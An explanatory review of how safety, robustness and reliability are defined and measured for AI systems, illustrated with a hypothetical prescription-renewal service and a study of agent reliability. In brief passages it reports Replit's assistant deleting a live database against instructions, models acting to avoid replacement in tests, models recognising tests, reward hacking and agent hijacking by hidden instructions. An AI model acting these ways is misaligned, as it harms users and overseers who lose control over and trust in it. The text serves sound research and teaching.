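# Safe, Robust and Reliable AI, and What Still Stands in the Way of Fully Automated Services

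## What do safety, robustness and reliability mean for an AI system?

Engineers and regulators look for safety, robustness and reliability in an artificial intelligence (AI) system before they let it work without supervision. Roughly, a reliable system does its job consistently, a robust one keeps doing it when circumstances change, and a safe one does not endanger people, property or the environment. A system can have one of these properties and lack another, so evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

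The terms are older than AI. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, traces reliability engineering to military electronics after the Second World War, and system safety, a separate discipline, to the American ballistic missile programmes of the 1950s. The US Air Force had blamed most of its aircraft accidents on pilots, but its missiles had no pilots, and four of a fleet of 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos during tests within 18 months of entering service. Investigators traced many of the early aerospace accidents to faults in design, operations and management.

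When a doctor reads every draft that an AI system produces, the doctor can catch some of its errors, but the service can go no faster than the doctor reads. If nobody reads the drafts, every error takes effect. The service then relies more heavily on the system's own safety, robustness and reliability, so it becomes important to know exactly what each of these properties guarantees.

### The standard definitions

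A common starting point is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, issued in January 2023. One of its chapters, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, among them privacy and fairness. It takes its definitions of reliability, robustness and safety from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary by two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC):

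- Reliability means that an item does what is required of it, without failing, over a stated period and under stated conditions.
- Robustness means that a system keeps performing as well as before "under a variety of circumstances".
- Safety means that a system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which appear in these three definitions.

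Each definition must be made specific before it can be applied to a real product. For reliability, this means stating what the system has to do, for how long, and under which operating conditions, which are the users, inputs and circumstances for which its developers designed and tested it. These conditions determine what counts as a failure. Leveson (2011) points out in *Engineering a Safer World* that if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. NIST wants reliability to hold over the whole life of the system, which a test score cannot show. A score of 95% for a medical system is an average over the test cases on the day of the test. It doesn't show whether the system will do as well next year, or whether the errors fall mostly on one group of patients.

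The definition of robustness leaves more unspecified, because "a variety of circumstances" could mean almost anything. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), a standard on mathematical proofs of robustness, ties the property to a domain, meaning a set of possible inputs that the developer describes by their attributes. For a system that captures faces, the description might require a face of at least 40 by 40 pixels with more than 70% of it visible. Developers can sometimes prove robustness within such a domain. For example, if a system correctly labels a photograph as a car, a proof of local robustness could establish that every version of that photograph rotated by up to 5 degrees gets the same label. Each new photograph would need its own proof. A global proof would cover all possible inputs, but a meaningful input is hard to define when the features are single pixels.

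A second standard in the same series, still a draft (ISO/IEC, 2025), defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No test could establish that, so the draft's actual requirements are narrower: the developer must start by naming the disturbances the system should withstand, then set and justify thresholds for its performance under them. The draft also distinguishes in-domain from out-of-distribution robustness. A speech recogniser built for the German of Germany shows in-domain robustness if it works well with a cheap microphone or with people talking in the background, since these occur within its intended use. Working well on Austrian German would show out-of-distribution robustness.

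The second half of that split concerns distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. The shift need not involve any unfamiliar input. ISO/IEC give the example of a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women but used by a group that is 80% male. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system gets 85% of words right for men and 95% for women. With equal numbers it scores 90%. With 80% men it scores 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 95 = 87%. Performance drops by three points because the mix of speakers changed, even though the system and the kinds of voice it processes did not.

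A definition of safety also leaves the conditions open, along with the kind of harm and how much danger counts as danger. The ISO/IEC wording lists life, health, property and the environment but sets no threshold of probability, and almost any medical act endangers health slightly. It also omits losses that other traditions count. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss, which may be of money, information or the mission itself. Somebody still has to decide which losses are unacceptable. A clinic, for example, might have to decide whether to count a leaked record as well as a wrong dose.

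### One service, four faults

A hypothetical service that renews repeat prescriptions makes the differences easier to see. When a patient asks for another three months of a drug, the system reads the patient's record, applies the clinic's written rules, and either issues or refuses the renewal.

The first faulty version gives different answers to the same request, renewing on the first run and refusing on the second, though nothing in the record has changed. If the rules allow only one answer, at least one of the runs was wrong, so the service does not perform as required and is unreliable. In particular, it lacks consistency, which means giving the same outcome when the same task is run again. Consistency is only part of reliability, since a service that wrongly refused the request on every run would also be consistent. The fault is also easy to miss, because a tester who tries each case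 once may happen to see the right answer every time.

The second version works well until the clinic changes its record software. The old software wrote a daily dose as 10 milligrams. The new software writes the same dose as two tablets of 5 milligrams, and the system reads it as 5 milligrams. This version is not robust. Whether it is also unreliable depends on the operating conditions its makers specified. If they promised correct renewals only for records in the old format, then under the definition it has not failed, just as the brakes had not, even though the patient gets half the intended dose. A clinic buying such a service would want to know who is responsible for noticing a format change.

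The third version is consistent and handles every record format. But it always renews a blood-pressure drug that is dangerous in pregnancy, even when a patient's records show that she is pregnant. The clinic's rules don't forbid this, because whoever wrote them assumed that a doctor would notice. A tester who compared the system's decisions with the rules would mark all of them correct. The service is reliable but unsafe, and more testing of the same kind would only increase confidence in it.

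The fourth version refuses every request, so it never gives a patient the wrong drug. It is harmless in that narrow sense, but useless. Leveson makes the same point about nuclear weapons, where the surest protection against an accidental detonation is not to build the weapon. In medicine, even the narrow sense is doubtful, because a refusal endangers a patient who runs out of tablets and has no doctor to turn to that week. The fourth version would still get a perfect score on a safety measure based only on the renewals issued. Leveson counts health care among the fields in which safety is part of the system's purpose, whereas in a chemical plant safety limits how the plant may pursue its purpose.

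### Whether reliability contains the other two

Standards writers and safety engineers disagree on how safety, robustness and reliability fit together. ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 quality model for AI systems, makes robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability, as ISO/IEC note in their standard on proofs. NIST discusses robustness under the heading "Valid and Reliable" and covers safety in a separate section. The two still overlap, because NIST says a robust system should keep potential harm to people low when it operates in an unexpected setting, which is a safety requirement. Researchers at Princeton classify both robustness and safety as parts of reliability.

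There is a reasonable case for the ISO/IEC 25059 ordering. If a developer includes bad microphones and rare words in the stated operating conditions, then performing as required under those conditions already includes withstanding them, and in-domain robustness is simply reliability on the harder cases. The ordering fits out-of-distribution robustness less well, because reliability covers only the stated conditions, and Austrian speech lies outside those stated for the German recogniser. The developer can widen the conditions to include it, but some inputs will always remain outside them, and NIST wants robustness to extend to unanticipated uses, for which nobody can have stated a requirement.

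The disagreement has practical consequences for safety. Leveson disputes the belief that accidents will not happen if components and systems do not fail, which she regards as among the most widespread in engineering. Her best-known counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The engineers who wrote the onboard software had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the descent engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

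Leveson's earlier paper describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England that comes even closer to the prescription service, because the fault lay in a rule that looked prudent. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had instructions that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. It did this when a signal indicated low oil in a gearbox. By coincidence, the catalyst had just gone in and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere. Leveson observes that if anyone had foreseen the sequence, the engineers would simply have required the water valve to open before the catalyst valve.

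The dispute is partly about definitions. On the wider view of reliability, a fully reliable system would also be safe, because requirements such as "do not overheat the reactor" or "do not renew this drug in pregnancy" would make the same behaviour count as a failure. But this assumes a complete list of requirements, and both accidents happened because the people who wrote the list did not know what was missing from it. Measuring how often a system meets the listed requirements cannot reveal the missing ones. Finding them takes hazard analysis, which starts from the harm and asks how the system could cause it. Leveson's cases involve conventional software with written specifications. More requirements are probably missing for an AI system that has learned from examples, since its developers may never have written down much of what they require of it.

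The two properties can also conflict. In Leveson's example, a stronger pressure tank fails less often, but when it ruptures, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. In the prescription service, the clinic might add a rule to refuse any request where the record does not show whether the patient is pregnant. The service would then issue fewer dangerous renewals, but it would also refuse more patients who are entitled to one. Someone has to decide how many such refusals are worth one avoided injury, because the definitions don't specify it.

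### Assisted and fully automated services

How much this matters depends on what happens to the system's output. In an assisted service, a person reviews the output before it takes effect. In a fully automated service, the AI's decision takes effect without a person approving that case. The line between the two is easy to blur in practice. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a scale of five levels, from A0 to A4, that helps to define it. The third column below applies the scale to the prescription service.

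| Level | Name | The prescription service at this level | Kind of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the doctor the patient's drug history | Assisted |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends that the doctor renew or refuse | Assisted |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the renewal, which goes out once a doctor approves it | Assisted |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Issues renewals itself for a fixed list of drugs | Fully automated |
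| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Adjusts the treatment itself as new test results arrive | Fully automated |

The border between A2 and A3 separates assisted from fully automated services. Liu and Liu call it the delegation boundary. Below it, a person must give explicit and informed authorisation for the particular case before the action goes ahead. Above it, the action can go ahead without authorisation given for that case at that time. So a doctor who approved the list of drugs last year, or who looks through a sample of renewals at the end of each month, does not keep the service at A2. This supervision may be valuable, but the doctor no longer decides the case. A doctor who clicks "approve" without reading does not meet the requirement for A2 either, because the authorisation is not informed.

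Other papers make a similar distinction between advising and acting. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) places the critical transition at Level 3, where the system moves from giving advice to carrying out delegated tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, treats drafting medical orders for a clinician to approve and placing them autonomously as different degrees of agency, even if the text of the orders is the same.

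That review covers AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, over several steps, towards a goal. An agent in the prescription service might look up the patient's latest kidney test, find that it is out of date, book a new one, and use the result to decide what to do next. ISO/IEC standards define an agent more broadly, as anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them towards a goal, and so treat any neural network as a kind of agent. Agents in the narrower sense make the delegation boundary harder to place, because a single request may set off a dozen actions and a person may have approved only some of them.

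Liu and Liu deal with this by assigning a level to each pair of task and action within a particular workflow. A single product could then be at A3 for renewing a prescription and at A1 for changing the dose. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work by patient, with the AI system acting autonomously in some cases and playing a supporting role in the others.

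An arrangement of that kind needs a way to tell which patients belong in which group. One way is deferral, in which the system hands over the cases it is likely to get wrong. If the system's own confidence decides which cases it hands over, that confidence must be well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. If a well-calibrated system gives 90% confidence to each of a thousand renewals, about 900 will be correct. A system that states 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time is just as accurate on those thousand, but a clinic that left every decision above 95% unchecked would let through a hundred errors when it expected ten.

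Liu and Liu present their scale as a proposal and ask for independent tests of whether different users would reach the same classification. They also treat greater autonomy as optional, so A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a given task. The level alone is a poor guide to how much could go wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (2026) compares two tools at the same level of autonomy, one that writes internal administrative summaries and one that explains a consent form to trial participants, and concludes that the strictness of the controls should depend on the stakes as well as the autonomy. Renewing a hay-fever tablet and renewing a blood thinner could both be A3, but a clinic would have good reason to ask for far more evidence before delegating the blood thinner renewal.

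## Why are the three pursued as one research agenda?

The large programmes in this field mostly work on safety, robustness and reliability together, although a system can have one without the others and a research group could specialise in just one. One reason is that machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from examples, has weaknesses that damage all three. Another is that improving one property can make another worse.

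### Shared causes

In a machine-learning component, training examples replace a written specification, according to the US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The component learns a rule from the examples, but nobody states what that rule is. The rule may rely on a correlation that holds only in those examples, a problem researchers call shortcut learning.

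Suppose the prescription service learned from the records of a clinic where one doctor saw the frailest patients and used her own template. The system might learn to refuse requests on that template without learning what made the patients frail. It would look reliable in a test because it would agree with the clinic's past decisions. When the doctor retired and her patients moved to the ordinary template, it would start issuing renewals they should not have. The service would lack both robustness and safety because of a single learned rule.

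Such a rule is hard to find and remove. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) explains why the usual methods of software safety do not carry over. The behaviour of a learned system depends on numerical weights that people cannot read, and the system has no separate modules to check for errors. A short patch cannot make it error-free. Developers also train and test it on individual cases, which gives them limited evidence about the cases they left out.

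The other shared cause is that the training data stop matching the conditions in which the system is used. Learning algorithms have traditionally assumed that inputs come from a single, unchanging distribution. The National Academies observe that these algorithms break down when the distribution changes, as it always does in real use. The same statistical approach gives little weight to rare events. A situation that comes up once in 100,000 training cases hardly affects the average error the algorithm minimises, even if it is the one most likely to injure somebody.

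The best image classifier cited in the committee's report gets 97.0% of answers right on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, whereas a common baseline for safety-critical systems is one error in a billion. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times higher. The comparison is rough, since most misclassified photographs would harm nobody, but it reflects a difference in what each field expects. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania who chaired the committee, says in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97%. The committee does not expect machine learning alone to close the gap. It wants engineers to design the surrounding system so that the whole is safer than its learned parts, for example by adding radar that still works when a camera-based recogniser fails.

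### A gain in one at the cost of another

ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), the research agenda of a European network, warns that demanding more robustness will in most cases make a system worse at its main task. According to the National Academies, this can happen because a model fitted to withstand every possible shift may be so conservative that it performs poorly.

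Suppose, with invented figures, that the prescription service has two versions. The standard version decides correctly on 98% of records in the clinic's usual format and 80% of records in unfamiliar formats. The robust version, which its developers trained to cope with any format, decides correctly on 93% of records in either group. If 5% of the records are unfamiliar, the standard version is right 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 80 = 97.1% of the time, so the robust version, at 93%, makes more than twice as many errors. The robust version is more accurate overall only when more than about 28% of the records are unfamiliar.

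The National Academies suggest combining several models or switching between them. A service that used the robust version only for unfamiliar formats would be right 97.75% of the time, which beats either version alone. But it would need to recognise unfamiliar formats, which is itself a research problem. A team that worked only on robustness could easily leave that problem out.

Too much caution can also reduce safety. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports a concern that developers will cause this problem by overestimating the worst case. For instance, a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag is likely to be hit from behind.

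### How the agenda took shape

The agenda in its present form goes back about ten years. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems about accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that the designers of a system did not intend. They were working at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they illustrated each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

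- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it has to treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, although it cannot ask somebody about every object.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
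- Distributional shift: it takes habits that worked in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Only the last of these is a robustness problem in the usual sense. With the broken vase and the disabled vision, as in the accident at the chemical reactor, the machine does what its designers asked for, but they asked for the wrong thing. Amodei and colleagues also gave a reason to expect such problems to grow. They argued that a system that only makes recommendations has relatively little potential to cause harm, while one with direct control can cause harm that people may be unable to correct. Liu and Liu's delegation boundary separates the same two situations.

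In September 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, opened a blog on safety research. In its first post, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini sorted the technical problems into specification, robustness and assurance (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same categories. It takes specification to mean that the system's behaviour matches what its designer intended, robustness that the system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance that its operators can analyse and understand it. Reliability is not a separate category, even though CSET describes the goal of the whole field as systems that operate "safely and reliably".

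In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues regrouped the field's work into four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue human values, which are hard to specify) and systemic safety, which covers wider hazards such as cyberattacks. They placed calibration under monitoring because an operator has to know when to trust a system and when to overrule it. They also set a much higher standard for robustness than earlier researchers had. Even a stop sign can appear in many ways. It may be tilted, half hidden or printed on a shirt, and drivers should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. They also wanted researchers to study agents that competently carry out the wrong routine, such as a digital assistant that successfully books a flight to the wrong city.

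They draw on older engineering to argue for starting early, citing an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. They also doubt that market pressure will produce safe designs. They argue that Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people.

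### Four recent programmes

Four programmes show where this work has led. The National Academies' study and the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* are American. ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, is a research network. The most recent, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, is an international list of priorities by Casper and Mindermann (2026) and a large group of contributors.

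| Programme | Who runs it | AI systems covered | Properties covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | A US study committee under George Pappas | Machine learning in physical systems, such as vehicles, robots in health care and the power grid | Reliability, robustness, resilience, and safety from physical harm |
| Science of Safe AI, Alur and colleagues | Researchers in a US National Science Foundation programme, with invited colleagues | Robots and control systems, extended to chatbots and clinical tools | Safety, with robustness as one part of it |
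| ELSA | The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, with EU funding | Machine learning in fields such as health, driving and cybersecurity | Robustness, safety, privacy and human oversight |
| Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann | Singapore, with over 100 contributors from 13 countries | General-purpose AI, including agents | Reliability, security and trustworthiness |

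The National Academies published their report in October 2025, with knowledge as of the end of 2024. Its central finding is that putting machine learning into physical systems safely "requires a new engineering discipline". Machine-learning researchers would have to think about whole systems, and safety engineers would have to accept components that are never perfect. The committee lists ten research gaps, which fall into four groups:

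- tools for specifying and collecting the data a component needs, and public benchmark data sets for safety-critical tasks;
- learning algorithms that work scenario by scenario, ways to prevent or detect shortcuts, and affordable methods for explaining a prediction;
- general methods for representing uncertainty about complex predictions, such as the shape of a tumour, and for calibrating it;
- proofs about larger neural networks, evaluation of whole applications over their working life, and metrics for particular tasks and conditions.

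The benchmark proposal shows most clearly how the three properties fit together. Each data set would divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each one. The developer would have to keep the risk (the probability of harm times its severity) below a set tolerance across a range of possible mixtures of scenarios. The error rates measure reliability, the range of mixtures tests robustness, and the severities and the tolerance account for safety.

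An invented example shows why it matters to combine error rates, harms and the mix of requests in one sum. Suppose the prescription service makes errors on 2% of routine renewals, each causing 1 unit of harm, and on 1% of blood-thinner renewals, each causing 100 units. In a clinic where 5% of requests are for blood thinners, the risk per request is 0.95 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.069. In a clinic with older patients, where the share is 20%, the risk is 0.216. This is about three times as high, although the overall error rate is lower, at 1.8% instead of 1.95%. If the highest tolerable risk is 0.1, the service is safe enough for the first clinic but too dangerous for the second, where it is more accurate.

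The National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below what society accepts in the given context, and they want engineers, companies, regulators and the public to set that level together. This supplies the threshold that the ISO/IEC definition of safety lacks, but it leaves open who decides when those groups disagree. Their committee also says that little of the work has been done. Machine-learning researchers have concentrated on the reliability of models in isolation, have begun to study their robustness, and have largely ignored resilience, the ability to perform or recover under conditions that nobody predicted.

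*Science of Safe AI* came out of a one-day workshop at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. The workshop's core participants held grants from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme that the National Science Foundation launched with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Alur and colleagues propose making safety a primary goal in the design of learning algorithms, which has traditionally focused mainly on accuracy. They want to bring together researchers who study how people use AI, learning theorists, builders of large models, and specialists in formal proof. They argue that public money should pay for this work because safety is hard to turn into revenue, so companies give it a lower priority.

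The workshop participants could not agree on one definition of safety. Some defined it by the states a system must avoid, such as a drone hitting the ceiling, and others by the attacks it can withstand. A third group defined it by the people who deal with the system, and for them a prediction that is correct for the wrong reasons is unsafe. Alur and colleagues add that in medicine every new patient may differ from everyone in the training data, so the system would have to check for each patient whether what it has learned applies. They also note that the statistical methods behind clinical trials suit small, structured data sets better than models that developers keep retraining.

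ELSA began in September 2022 with 26 founding members. Engel (2025) reported in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026* that the European Commission had extended its funding by a year, to the end of August 2026. Its three grand challenges are technical robustness and safety, collaborative learning that protects private data, and human agency and oversight. ELSA borrows its method from computer security. Researchers describe the threats a system faces before making claims about its robustness, because any guarantee depends on assumptions about the attacker. Where no guarantee is available, ELSA recommends combining systematic testing with redundancy and monitoring, since testing cannot cover every situation. Angelov (2026), in *ELSA*, counted more than 200 papers from the network by April 2026, when it was planning follow-up work, including a European initiative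 on frontier AI.

The Singapore Consensus is the only one of the four that focuses on general-purpose AI, and it leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars, which are central to the National Academies' study. It followed a meeting that Singapore hosted in May 2026. Casper and Mindermann divide the research into four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and making society resilient to the failures that still occur. They made resilience a separate area this year because incidents of misuse and malfunction kept increasing despite efforts to prevent them. The development chapter follows the classic engineering sequence of specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying the result.

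Casper and Mindermann call reliability and security concerns "leading bottlenecks to adoption" of AI agents. They ask for benchmarks that predict how reliably an agent will work in real use, defences against attackers who hijack an agent with hidden instructions, and ways to monitor and interrupt an agent while it runs. A companion report covers how to manage those risks. If Casper and Mindermann are right about the bottlenecks, companies have a commercial reason to pay for part of this research, which qualifies the claim in *Science of Safe AI* that safety is hard to monetise. But they also report that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and conclude that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them.

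### The dispute over the word "safety"

These programmes share much of their technical content, but researchers disagree about what "safety" should mainly refer to. Some use it to mean engineering dependable systems, while others use it mainly for catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including human extinction.

The National Academies restrict the word "safety" to physical harm to people, property and the environment. They describe "AI safety" as a broader and less well-defined topic, which they set aside without calling it unimportant. A narrow definition helps an engineer, who can list the ways a surgical robot might injure a patient and estimate how likely each one is. Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that discussions of superintelligent machines tend to become speculative and imprecise, and that researchers can study accidents without discussing such machines. Pushmeet Kohli, a research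 leader at DeepMind, goes further. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he considers making AI robust and reliable to be part of building it, as keeping a bridge standing is part of designing a bridge.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who come to the subject from other directions, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who reject the predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, which they regard as a continuation of reliability engineering. The count probably overstates that kind of work, because their search terms included "robust" and they drew mainly on peer-reviewed papers up to November 2023, leaving out online forums and most preprints,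 where work on catastrophic risk often appears. Still, the review shows that much safety research proceeds without any reference to extinction.

Researchers on the other side reply that people usually improve safety by learning from accidents, which requires surviving them. Hendrycks and colleagues quote a saying that aviation regulations "are written in blood", and point out that waiting for a catastrophe cannot prevent the first one. The worst case they and others consider is a loss of control, which Casper and Mindermann define as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. Casper and Mindermann say current systems are not capable enough for this, but some have acted to avoid being replaced in certain test scenarios.

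Some research serves both purposes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees by combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British government research programme at ARIA, proposes guarantees of this type for physical systems, partly to make society less vulnerable to future "rogue AIs". The ISO/IEC definition of safety could also cover both camps' concerns, because a system that escaped human control would endanger life. The camps disagree mainly over which dangers deserve attention and money first.

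For a service such as prescription renewal, the engineering sense covers most of what can go wrong. The other camp's concerns become relevant once the system can tell when it is being tested. Engineers normally assume that a component behaves the same on the test bench as in use, which is true of a brake because it cannot detect a test. Casper and Mindermann report that some AI models have begun to show signs of recognising tests, which makes the results of some safety evaluations less trustworthy. This matters even to a clinic with no interest in catastrophic risk, because relying on such results would lead it to overestimate its evidence that the system is reliable.

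## How reliable are AI systems now?

Developers usually test an AI agent by running it once on each task in a fixed set and reporting the share it completes. Agents have improved very quickly on that measure. But a single run can't show whether the agent would complete the same task again, or would still complete it if a customer phrased the request differently, and a fully automated service needs an agent that does both.

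### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the reliability of agents built on 15 models. Failures in products already on the market prompted the study. For example, Replit's coding assistant had deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

The researchers, all at Princeton, looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other industries judge their systems and found four recurring concerns: whether a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), whether it copes with changed conditions (robustness), whether it can predict when it is likely to fail (predictability), and how much damage its failures do (safety). They turned these concerns into twelve metrics.

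| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Actions, by type | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Actions, by order | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost and running time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal accuracy |
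| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool names |
| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio after a rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and outcome, subtracted from 1 |
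| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are, counting only tasks that have one |

All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, so it covers more than NIST's definition of reliability. The researchers report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score well on average.

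None of these metrics gives the probability that a system will work without failure, which is how engineers usually define reliability. Rabanser and colleagues say that this definition doesn't yet transfer to general-purpose agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or which requests an agent will meet. The definition is easier to apply to a narrow service. In the hypothetical prescription service, written rules define most errors and the clinic's past requests show the usual mix, so the clinic could at least try to estimate this probability.

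The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps, and each has one answer that a program can check. In τ-bench the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative, who talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. This makes τ-bench closer than GAIA to a service like prescription renewal. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the Princeton study used only the remaining 26.

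Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its output, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. They also used another model, GPT-4o, to write five rewordings of every task. In separate runs, they made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the transcripts for broken rules.

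The models in the study date from early 2024 to mid-2026. The OpenAI models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 in two settings, and GPT-5.5. The Google models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, and the Anthropic models were Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8 came too late to be included, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the full results. All three companies have since released stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

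### How the consistency score works

An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the outcome was the same every time, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

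An earlier preprint of the study used an incorrect formula for consistency. It applied a small-sample correction to the variation between runs, which inflated the variation by a quarter for five runs. Every task with both successes and failures then scored below zero, and the formula rounded the score up to zero. An agent that succeeded four times in five got the same score as one that succeeded three times in five. This made agents look less consistent than they were, and the preprint's consistency figures are not comparable with the final ones.

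### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. This is easiest to see by comparing an older and a newer model of the same family. The Gemini figures below are from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, and the GPT figures are from the pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

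| Older and newer model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7%, 79.2% | 0.74, 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5%, 76.2% | 0.78, 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0%, 80.8% | 0.72, 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8%, 82.1% | 0.81, 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3%, 79.5% | 0.81, 0.89 |

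The two columns are on different scales, and the reliability score starts higher, so it has less room to rise. It is fairer to compare how much of the gap to a perfect score each newer model closed. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro makes half as many errors as 2.5 Pro, but it closed only 18% of the gap in reliability (from 0.22 to 0.18). On τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash closed 53% of the gap in accuracy and 50% of the gap in reliability. Reliability therefore lagged clearly on GAIA, which is open-ended, and only slightly on τ-bench, which is structured. The researchers likewise report moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

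Some of the gain on τ-bench also comes from counting accuracy twice. The predictability part of the overall score is the Brier score, and an agent that always reported 100% confidence would get a Brier score equal to its accuracy. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 80.8% and predictability from 0.60 to 0.82. The higher accuracy could account for nearly all of the improvement in predictability, even if the newer model were no better at identifying its own mistakes.

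The separate metrics are more informative than the total. Most agents now cope well with broken tools by retrying or finding another way. Reworded instructions still cause trouble, which is surprising because a failed tool seems like the harder problem. When the questions on GAIA were reworded, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its normal accuracy, and 3.5 Flash kept 88%. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy from rewording on τ-bench, where there are few valid ways to handle a request and a slight misreading often leads to the same action. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search.

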